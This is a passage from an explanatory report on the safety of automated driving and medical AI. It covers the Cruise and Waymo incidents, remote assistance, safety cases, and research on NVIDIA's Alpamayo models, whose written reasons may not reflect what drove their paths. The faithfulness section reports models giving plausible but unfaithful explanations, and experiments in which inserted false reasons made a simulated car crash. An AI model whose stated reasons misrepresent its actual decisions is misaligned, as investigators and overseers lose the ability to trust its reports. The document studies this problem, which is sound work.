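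Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and accounted for the possibility that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Uber removed action suppression, let the software brake hard to make a crash less severe, and quadrupled the rate at which braking could build up. It changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

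In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time, but this tested only one known case. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression. However, it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is little evidence of how the software would perform on the 45 mph road where the original designers had worried about false alarms.

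Streetsblog SF (2019) reported that prosecutors had brought no criminal charges against Uber, which settled with the victim's family. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that, as of November 2019, prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge the safety driver. They later charged her, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Cruise suffered more from its handling of the crash than from the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but Cruise's representatives did not mention it. They played a video and expected regulators to ask questions, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator.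 Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff had intended to mislead anyone.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company then withdrew its cars across the United States, as Fortune (2024) reported. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change the collision-detection software, so that a car would stay still after a crash like this one. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its employees. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the following month.

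## Waymo's driverless taxis and the argument that they are safe

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, kept expanding after Cruise withdrew its cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts its fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. Waymo's taxis carry no driver, unlike Uber's test cars, which relied on a person in the driver's seat as a fallback. When a taxi's software has low confidence in what to do, it contacts a remote worker, who may be in another state.

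### Questions to a remote agent

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives to a driverless vehicle. It differs from remote driving, in which the person steers. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes Waymo's "fleet response" agents, who answer questions from the cars. The car's software uses the agent's answer as one piece of information and still decides whether to move, where and how fast.

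A car that stops to request help usually loses only a little time. But the software decides when to involve a person, so the arrangement offers no protection when the software is confident and wrong. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian because its software had wrongly concluded that she had hit the side of the car, a conclusion that gave it no reason to request help. The agent can also be wrong, and may override a sensible precaution by the car.

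### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes the software also asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its service was small. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

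Such a backlog can build quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten agents each need 30 seconds per question, so together they answer 20 a minute. At 15 questions a minute, they keep up easily and delays last only seconds. If the rate doubles to 30, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes for an agent.

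SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports from a later city hearing that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo apologised at the hearing and said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, and Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

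Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. That seems right as far as driving goes, since Waymo mentions no car that misjudged a dark junction in its account. But the software determined how often cars requested help, and Waymo's first remedy was to change it by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they would proceed "more decisively". Fewer requests shorten the queues, but agents no longer check some of the decisions they used to check.

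A small remote team can serve thousands of cars only if the cars need help at different times, and a power cut makes them all need it at once. Sensors that all fail in the same heavy rain pose a similar problem. Missy Cummings, who studies automated vehicles at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the episode showed a need to regulate how operators use remote staff.

### Stopped school buses

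In Texas and other states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. The company explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

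The cars have a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. It had been in place for some time without causing this problem, until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. This rule and the rule to wait for school buses both make sense separately, but the car put the wrong one first, a mistake of the same kind as in the care robot's choice among three routes to the pharmacy.

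Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus with its stop arm still out. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new version. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

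By then NHTSA had opened an investigation. In October it reasoned that, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the incident it knew of was probably not the only one. It was right, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would do so.

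The incidents continued after the update. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils on the other side of the road. Three human drivers went past the bus. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody crashed. The NTSB, whose account is preliminary, counted six vehicles passing the bus, five of them with human drivers.

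Here the car's first response was correct, but the human agent's answer reversed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software estimated a 50% chance that the bus's signals were active, and that agents answer such questions wrongly one time in a hundred. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still about one in a hundred, ten times the one-in-a-thousand limit suggested for the Cruise car. The limit here would be less strict, because most cars that pass a bus hit nobody. But waiting for a bus is such a small delay that it would be worth asking a second agent.

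NHTSA opened a further review, called a recall query, of 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026. The agency will examine whether the update was adequate, since most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because the update may have fixed the fault that the engineers found while other causes, such as wrong answers from agents, kept producing the same behaviour for a few months.

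### Recalls in 2026

Waymo has since filed at least four more recalls.

| Filed in 2026 | Vehicles | What the cars could do |
|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Drive onto a flooded road |
| July | 3,871 | Enter freeway construction zones at speed |
| November | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it |
| November | 4,488 | Respond wrongly to a person directing traffic |

The May figure comes from NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The last recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished that update by 6 November.

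The freeway problem has been harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April, and seven that drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on a single day in May. Some had failed to recognise the zone. Others gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, the same kind of mistake as with the school buses but involving different rules. Waymo took its cars off the freeways, updated the software and began returning them in late June.

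Waymo's taxis had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. California's motor vehicle department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country, and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

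### From a claim to the doubts that could defeat it

A company that wants to run a driverless taxi service has to give some reason to believe that it is safe, which it does in a safety case. The case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the claims and the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), use the term "defeater" for a doubt that, if true, would undermine part of the case.

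Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) set out Waymo's approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The top claim is that the service is free of unreasonable risk, which is weaker than claiming that nothing will go wrong. They look for hazards in the vehicle's hardware and software, in its behaviour on the road, and in the daily running of the service. The December backlog belongs to the last group. Before a release, the company predicts how safe the service will be, and afterwards it has to compare that prediction with what the cars do.

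An invented fragment of such a case might claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses until the bus turns off its signals. Three smaller claims support it:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises active signals | Results on recorded encounters with buses | Low sun or a parked lorry may hide the signals |
| Having recognised them, the car stays stopped | Simulated encounters | A later release may change the behaviour |
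| If the software is unsure, the agent answers correctly | An audit of past answers | Agents may do worse when they are busy |

According to the argument, a car can pass a bus only if one of these claims fails. That is also open to doubt, because a car might recognise the signals and still move to let an ambulance through. The people who maintain the case must answer each defeater with new evidence, change the system, or judge the doubt small enough to accept. For the second row, they might repeat the simulations for every release. That would have helped in August 2025 only if the simulations had included a bus that the software might classify as delayed by the car.

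Evidence also varies in strength. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to ask how likely a result would be if the claim were false. Suppose the software would pass a set of familiar simulations with a probability of 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Passing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.99 / 0.8, or about 1.2, so the result adds little support. Passing a harder test, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, would multiply the odds by nine.

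### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's main evidence for the top claim is its crash record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared this record with that of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention. The study covers driving without anyone at the wheel through January 2025. The researchers counted Waymo's crashes from reports that federal rules require the company to file, and estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

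The largest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer in which an airbag went off (76 to 98 percent). Across all crash types combined, Waymo's cars had lower rates of injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments, and the differences were statistically significant. Waymo's cars were not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types. The company has since claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats.

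Waymo's own researchers led the study, and critics dispute the human crash rate it uses as a baseline. Police records miss some minor crashes, so researchers estimate how many, and a higher estimate makes Waymo look better. If about a third of injury crashes go unreported, correcting for them raises the human rate by half. Without that correction, a 96 percent reduction in crashes at junctions would become 94 percent, so the dispute matters little there.

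A more serious objection is that the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and that a taxi company should have to match careful drivers. Even if careful drivers had only half the average number of injury crashes at junctions, the reduction would still be 92 percent. No plausible choice of baseline would remove gains this large. The result for the worst crashes is less certain because they are rare, and a handful more or fewer would change it a good deal.

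The bigger gap is in what the comparison covers. It ends before Waymo opened freeway trips to the public, so it provides no evidence about closed freeway lanes. The school bus passings don't appear in it or in any later crash count, because no car hit anyone while passing a bus. Crash rates measure only harm that has already happened, so a car that regularly drives past stop arms may have an excellent crash rate until a child steps in front of it. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026.

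### The rule of three

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are also the outcome with the least evidence. If a company's cars have killed nobody, it can put an upper limit on their death rate, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

Suppose each mile carries the same small probability p of a death. The probability of n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a record is the one that would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

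(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if something has not happened in n trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/n.

Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA. If there had been no deaths in that distance, the upper limit on their death rate would have been 3 per 100 million miles. The rate on American roads is about 1.2, so even with a perfect record, the cars could still have been more than twice as deadly as human drivers. Lowering the limit to 1.2 would take 250 million miles without a death. At two million miles a week, the remaining 150 million would take 75 weeks, or until about the end of 2026. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives 275 million miles, from a similar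 calculation with a slightly lower human rate.

A single death raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n and the distance needed to roughly 400 million miles, so it matters which deaths count. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a junction, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but crash statistics for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so leaving this death out would bias the comparison.

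The rule also assumes that every mile tests the same system on the same kind of road. Waymo changes its software continually, and the August 2025 release made the cars worse around school buses. Miles driven before a release are evidence about the cars after it only if the release did not make them less safe, and Waymo needs the other parts of its safety case to show that. The national death rate is also a poor comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways, while most of Waymo's driving has been on city streets.

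### Can a written argument be trusted?

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, warns of confirmation bias: people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She argues that engineers should try to show that it is unsafe. A well-known example of the problem is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and treated the work largely as paperwork.

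Another complaint is that a safety case doesn't show how confident anyone should be in it. Two assessors may both accept that a service is free of unreasonable risk when one is 90 percent sure and the other 99.99 percent. That confidence is hard to quantify. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found that they could give implausible results.

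Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. To counter confirmation bias, they would make the search for defeaters part of the work and record each one with the reply to it, so that later readers can see which doubts someone considered. To estimate confidence cautiously, they suggest adding up the doubts about each premise, because the doubt about the conclusion is at most their total. With doubts of 1, 2 and 5 percent about the three claims on school buses, and 2 percent about the argument joining them, the conclusion could be wrong with a probability of up to 10 percent. The individual figures are still matters of judgement, but adding them up shows that more evidence would help most on the remote agents, which account for 5 of the 10 percent.

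Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York also defend safety cases but want them to cover more. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), they call for arguments that are "balanced, integrated and grounded". They would begin with the whole system in its surroundings and with who gains and who bears the risk, and only then turn to the AI component. In the power cut, a safety case about the car alone could have been entirely correct and still missed the problem with the ambulance, because that problem came from the ratio of cars to agents.

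The defenders' best point is that a written safety argument, unlike a bare assurance, can be challenged and revised. That only works if someone has both a reason to challenge it and the facts to do so. Waymo's engineers found the August fault themselves within weeks, but much of the evidence that the problem had outlasted the update came from the school district, whose buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass them. No comparable outsider films the cars at every closed freeway lane. A safety case is much weaker when only its owner can test it against the record than when a regulator or a school district can challenge it.

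### The United Nations regulation

Regulators are nevertheless adopting safety cases. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) summarises what a manufacturer must do:

- run an audited safety management system for as long as the vehicles are in use
- show that its tests, including simulations, are credible
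- demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk
- monitor the vehicles on the road and report on their performance
- fit each vehicle with a recorder for safety data.

The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, which is a stricter but vaguer benchmark than the average driver in Waymo's crash study. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The manufacturer must state the conditions in which the system may drive, such as types of road, weather and light, and argue that it has dealt with the hazards there. Under the draft, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but there are no numerical limits. One of the drafting group's chairs confirmed in March that the rules rely more on safety cases, management systems and monitoring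 than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

That approach depends heavily on the judgment of whoever assesses the safety case. A fixed test is easier to apply, but a manufacturer can tune a system to pass it, and such tests would be hard to write for situations such as a power cut or a police officer disappearing behind a van. The monitoring requirement is probably the more important safeguard, because it obliges the manufacturer to report events that contradict its safety argument.

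The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, one country's approval of a vehicle is valid in all the others that apply the regulation (No. 185). The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but CTV News reported that the secretary of the responsible working party, who is the better authority, gave the date as January 2027.

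Even then, the rules will not bind Waymo in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 treaty decides through its own procedures whether to adopt them, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into its regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior government approval. For now, the outside checks on Waymo are federal recalls and investigations, and state powers like the one California used to close its freeways to the cars.

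## A driving model that writes out its reasons

To find out why the Uber and Cruise cars acted as they did, investigators pieced together logs of object classes, predicted paths and braking commands. Some newer driving software also leaves a record in plain English, writing a sentence such as "nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left of the lane" before it plans a path. Engineers call this a vision-language-action model because it takes in camera images, writes text and outputs a movement.

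The chip company NVIDIA described one of these models in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) and has since released several successors. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* describes the hope that a car able to justify a swerve will be easier to certify, audit and defend. That depends on the written reason being related to why the car swerved.

### From camera images to a path

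In NVIDIA's experiments, Alpamayo-R1 receives two seconds of video from two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with the car's recent motion and sometimes its route. An encoder turns each image into tokens, the units a language model processes. The language model then writes an explanation about 40 tokens long. Another component, the action expert, plans the car's movement for roughly the next six seconds.

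The action expert starts from random numbers and adjusts them over a few steps until they form a plausible plan. The finished plan has 64 pairs, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how tightly the car turns. Ordinary equations of motion convert these into positions. For example, the change in heading is curvature × speed × time. At 10 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 50 metres (a curvature of 0.02), the car turns 0.02 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.02 radians, or about one degree, in each tenth of a second.

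The action expert can use everything the language model computed from the images and the car's motion, as well as the explanation. It could therefore steer around the truck even if the explanation never mentioned it, and nothing in this design stops it from learning to ignore the explanation.

### How NVIDIA made the explanations

Recordings of human driving show what drivers did but not why, so the researchers had to add the reasons afterwards. They found existing collections of explanations unsuitable. Some explanations gave vague advice to be cautious or cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. Others referred to events that had not yet happened when the driver acted.

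Their own dataset, Chain of Causation, covers 700,000 video segments. Each explanation contains at most one decision about speed and one about steering, chosen from fixed lists that include "yield" and "lane change". It then gives the causes, which must be visible in the two seconds before a chosen moment. That moment is usually half a second before the driver reacts. Human labellers mark the possible causes before watching the next six seconds to see what the driver did.

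People verified about a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. As a check, the researchers had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers matched human answers 92 percent of the time. By this measure, the structured explanations scored more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form ones.

The check shows that the explanations are reasonable, but not that they are true. If a driver brakes as a cyclist wobbles and a light turns amber, the recording looks the same whichever one the driver was responding to. Alpamayo-R1 therefore learned to write plausible reconstructions of drivers' reasons.

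### Rewarding agreement between reason and path

After this training, the model's explanations and paths sometimes conflicted. At one stop sign, the explanation described the car stopping and then accelerating, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. The researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a training program samples several outputs for the same scene, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely in future.

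A separate reasoning model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference explanation. To check whether the text agreed with the planned path, a set of rules converted the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compared them with the intention in the text. A match on both speed and steering scored 1, while a mismatch or text that the rules could not interpret scored 0. Another score penalised collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path.

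| Training | Path error (metres) | Explanation grade (0–5) | Agreement (0–1) | Close encounters (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| With explanation reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| With explanation and agreement rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| With explanation, agreement and safety rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

Rewarding the model only for good explanations made them read better but predict the car's actions less well. Adding the agreement reward corrected this. But the rules check only whether the text matches the path, so the model could earn full marks even if its explanations had no influence on its driving.

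### Driving results, in simulation and on the road

The main planning measure in *Alpamayo-R1* is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, using the best of six attempts. In difficult scenes, a version that wrote no text had an error of 0.994 metres, and one that wrote explanations had an error of 0.868 metres, about 13 percent less. A version that wrote only short action labels, with no causes, had an error of 0.928 metres, so about half of the improvement did not require reasons. The best-of-six measure understates every version's error, because a real car has to commit to one path.

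The researchers then let the model drive in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes. They chose 75 difficult 20-second scenes. The car left the road in 11 percent of scenes with Alpamayo-R1, compared with 17 percent with the version that wrote no text. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 percent, which the paper reports as a 25 percent reduction, but this is a difference of only about one scene in 75. When the researchers disregarded encounters that were not the car's fault, the average distance between incidents hardly changed (0.86 kilometres without explanations and 0.87 with them). The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

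Writing out its reasons slows the model down. On a workstation processor, it took 99 milliseconds to go from images to a path, compared with 29 for the version without text. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 1.4 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds.

There is much less evidence from real roads. NVIDIA put the model in a test vehicle, which drove through city traffic without human intervention, but the paper doesn't report the distance or number of trips. The test shows that the software can run in a car, but provides almost no evidence of how often it would fail.

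NVIDIA released the model's weights in December 2025 for non-commercial use and later renamed the model Alpamayo 1, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025). Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March 2026. Developers use the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super to train smaller models, not to run in a car, according to The Next Web. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced one small model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, in November. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on NVIDIA's in-car computer and writes an explanation only when it needs one. This saves time but leaves no written reasons for routine driving, and a crash can begin in a situation the software treats as routine.

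These releases are for developers and do not show that an Alpamayo model drives passengers in public service. At the January launch, NVIDIA (2026) named JLR, Lucid and Uber as companies interested in the models, but their interest does not mean they have deployed them.

Good simulator scores do not seem to require a large language model either. The camera-only model in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) has less than a hundredth of Alpamayo 1's parameters but scores higher than both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle what explanations contribute.

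### Testing whether the reason causes the action

A written reason and a path can agree because the reason helped determine the path, or because the same images determined both. To tell these apart, a researcher can keep the images fixed, edit or delete the reason, and see whether the path changes. The researcher can also erase the truck from the images and see whether both the reason and the path change.

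*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reported an early experiment of this general kind. Removing the written reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them greatly. But the researchers compared models they had trained with and without reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that such models can plan without written reasons, but not whether a model that writes reasons uses them to plan.

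Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasons written by four finished models. Any change in wording can shift the path slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The figures below are average shifts in metres.

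| Model | Reason deleted | Meaningless filler | Wrong decision inserted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION, two models from other developers, responded more to whether the reason slot contained normal text than to what the text meant. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than rewording the original. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to meaning, and changing the decision in three different ways moved its path 14 to 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. Yet deleting the reason had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. A likely explanation is that the reason usually repeats what the images already imply, so the model loses little without it, but a wrong reason can still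 pull the car off course.

The version of Alpamayo-R1 in this table was trained without reinforcement learning, so its results do not test the version that scored 0.83 for agreement. Alpamayo 1.5 did have that training. Surprisingly, in the 155 scenes where its written reason specified a move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71, slightly fewer than expected by chance. This measure is crude, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. But AutoVLA matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes from the same collection of drives, even though reversing the meaning of its text had much less effect than deleting it. Agreement between text and path is therefore poor evidence that one causes the other.

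When Manalu and colleagues erased an object cited in one of the model's reasons, the new reasons consistently left it out, but the paths did not always change to match. In one scene, the reason changed from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a stronger influence when they replaced the models' reasons during drives in CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated scenes. While Alpamayo 1.5 drove on an empty road, they repeatedly gave it a reason to brake for a car that did not exist. After 5.9 seconds, the model had travelled 20 metres less than in an undisturbed run.

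They then put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. The car crashed in all four trials with a pedestrian near the kerb and in three of four with the pedestrian in the middle of the road. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false statement had no effect. Without the false statement, the model stopped every time.

ORION's text also influenced its path, even when the text made no sense. A reason that made it brake was just as effective after the researchers shuffled its words into nonsense, and repeating the single word "depicts" was nearly twice as effective.

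NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real video, and CARLA's artificial images differ from that training data, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit. By contrast, in *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons in one real scene, and its path did not change. They also tested 13 models and found almost no correlation between accuracy on questions about cause and effect and accuracy in predicting paths, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

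These results are consistent if the reason is one input among several and matters most when the images are hard to interpret. That is awkward for safety because the reason comes from the same images, so it is likely to be least reliable in the scenes where it has the most influence.

### Unfaithful reasoning in language models

Researchers call a written reason faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. They questioned whether language models' reasons were faithful before anyone tested driving models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that hints planted in a question could shift models' answers by up to 36 percent. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the hints and gave other, plausible grounds for the answers.

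*RFEval* (2026) later tightened the definition by requiring that the reasoning and answer be consistent with each other, and that inserting contrary reasoning change what follows. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) reports *RFEval*'s finding that training in the style of reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful without making answers less accurate. NVIDIA met a similar problem when rewarding explanations alone made them agree less with the path.

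*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that a reason should be complete, meaning that it discloses every factor critical to the conclusion. This is hard to do in a single sentence. Suppose a car slows both for a pedestrian and for a turn at the next junction. A reason that cites only the pedestrian is true, but an engineer who relies on it will wrongly predict that the car would have kept its speed without the pedestrian.

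### The value of an imperfect reason

Even an unfaithful reason may improve driving, because learning to write about barriers and cyclists may train the network to notice them. Results in difficult scenes partly support this. Reasons can also help engineers find faults. Before reinforcement learning, Alpamayo-R1 described one construction site as an ordinary road, which suggested that it had overlooked the barriers. In CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck on a suburban street while citing speed bumps and animals that were not there. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text with a reason to accelerate, the car finished the route every time, which confirmed that the false reasons had been holding it back.

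A mismatch between the reason and the path may also be useful as a warning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to compare the two while the car is moving. This is difficult because a reason may refer to "the car ahead" while the path is only a list of positions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) tries to improve the reasons by training a driving planner with a second model that scores faithfulness.

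An engineer can test a misleading reason and discard it, but an investigator or a court may treat it as testimony. Suppose a car writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian and then hits her. A reader would naturally conclude that the software decided correctly and the brakes failed, when the planned path may never have included braking. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* warns that apparent faithfulness leads people to trust models without good grounds, and fluent, specific sentences make this more likely.

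In several of the earlier systems, the recorded reasons are inputs to the choice. Changing the decisive argument in the breast-clinic program, or the decisive clause in the care robot's principle, changes the result. Uber's logs were much harder to read but had the same advantage, because the software directly used the class it gave an object to predict that object's path.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that when a driving model's path depends closely on its written reasons, an error in the text can make the car hit someone. Loosening the link makes the car safer from such errors, but then the text does not explain what the car did. They suggest catching false statements before they reach the path planner, or limiting how far the text can influence safety-critical decisions.

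After a crash, investigators could check the model's written reason by running the decision again. They would need the recorded images, the exact version of the model and the random numbers it started from. They could then delete the reason, or erase the pedestrian from the images, and see whether the path changed. They could not run these tests if the safety recorder that the UN rules require kept only the written reason.

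## An AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah

The company Doctronic runs a program in Utah that renews prescriptions for people who have no refills left on a long-term medicine. Engineers can review a driving model's camera images to see what it missed, but this program relies largely on what patients tell it, and a patient may not know the most important fact.

The law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for one company for a limited time to learn whether the rules should change. In October 2025, it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

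The system is meant to reduce missed doses. One estimate links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

### One renewal, from pill bottle to pharmacy

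Suppose a 62-year-old woman has taken metformin for diabetes for years and has just run out. The steps she goes through come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed, although it is titled a draft.

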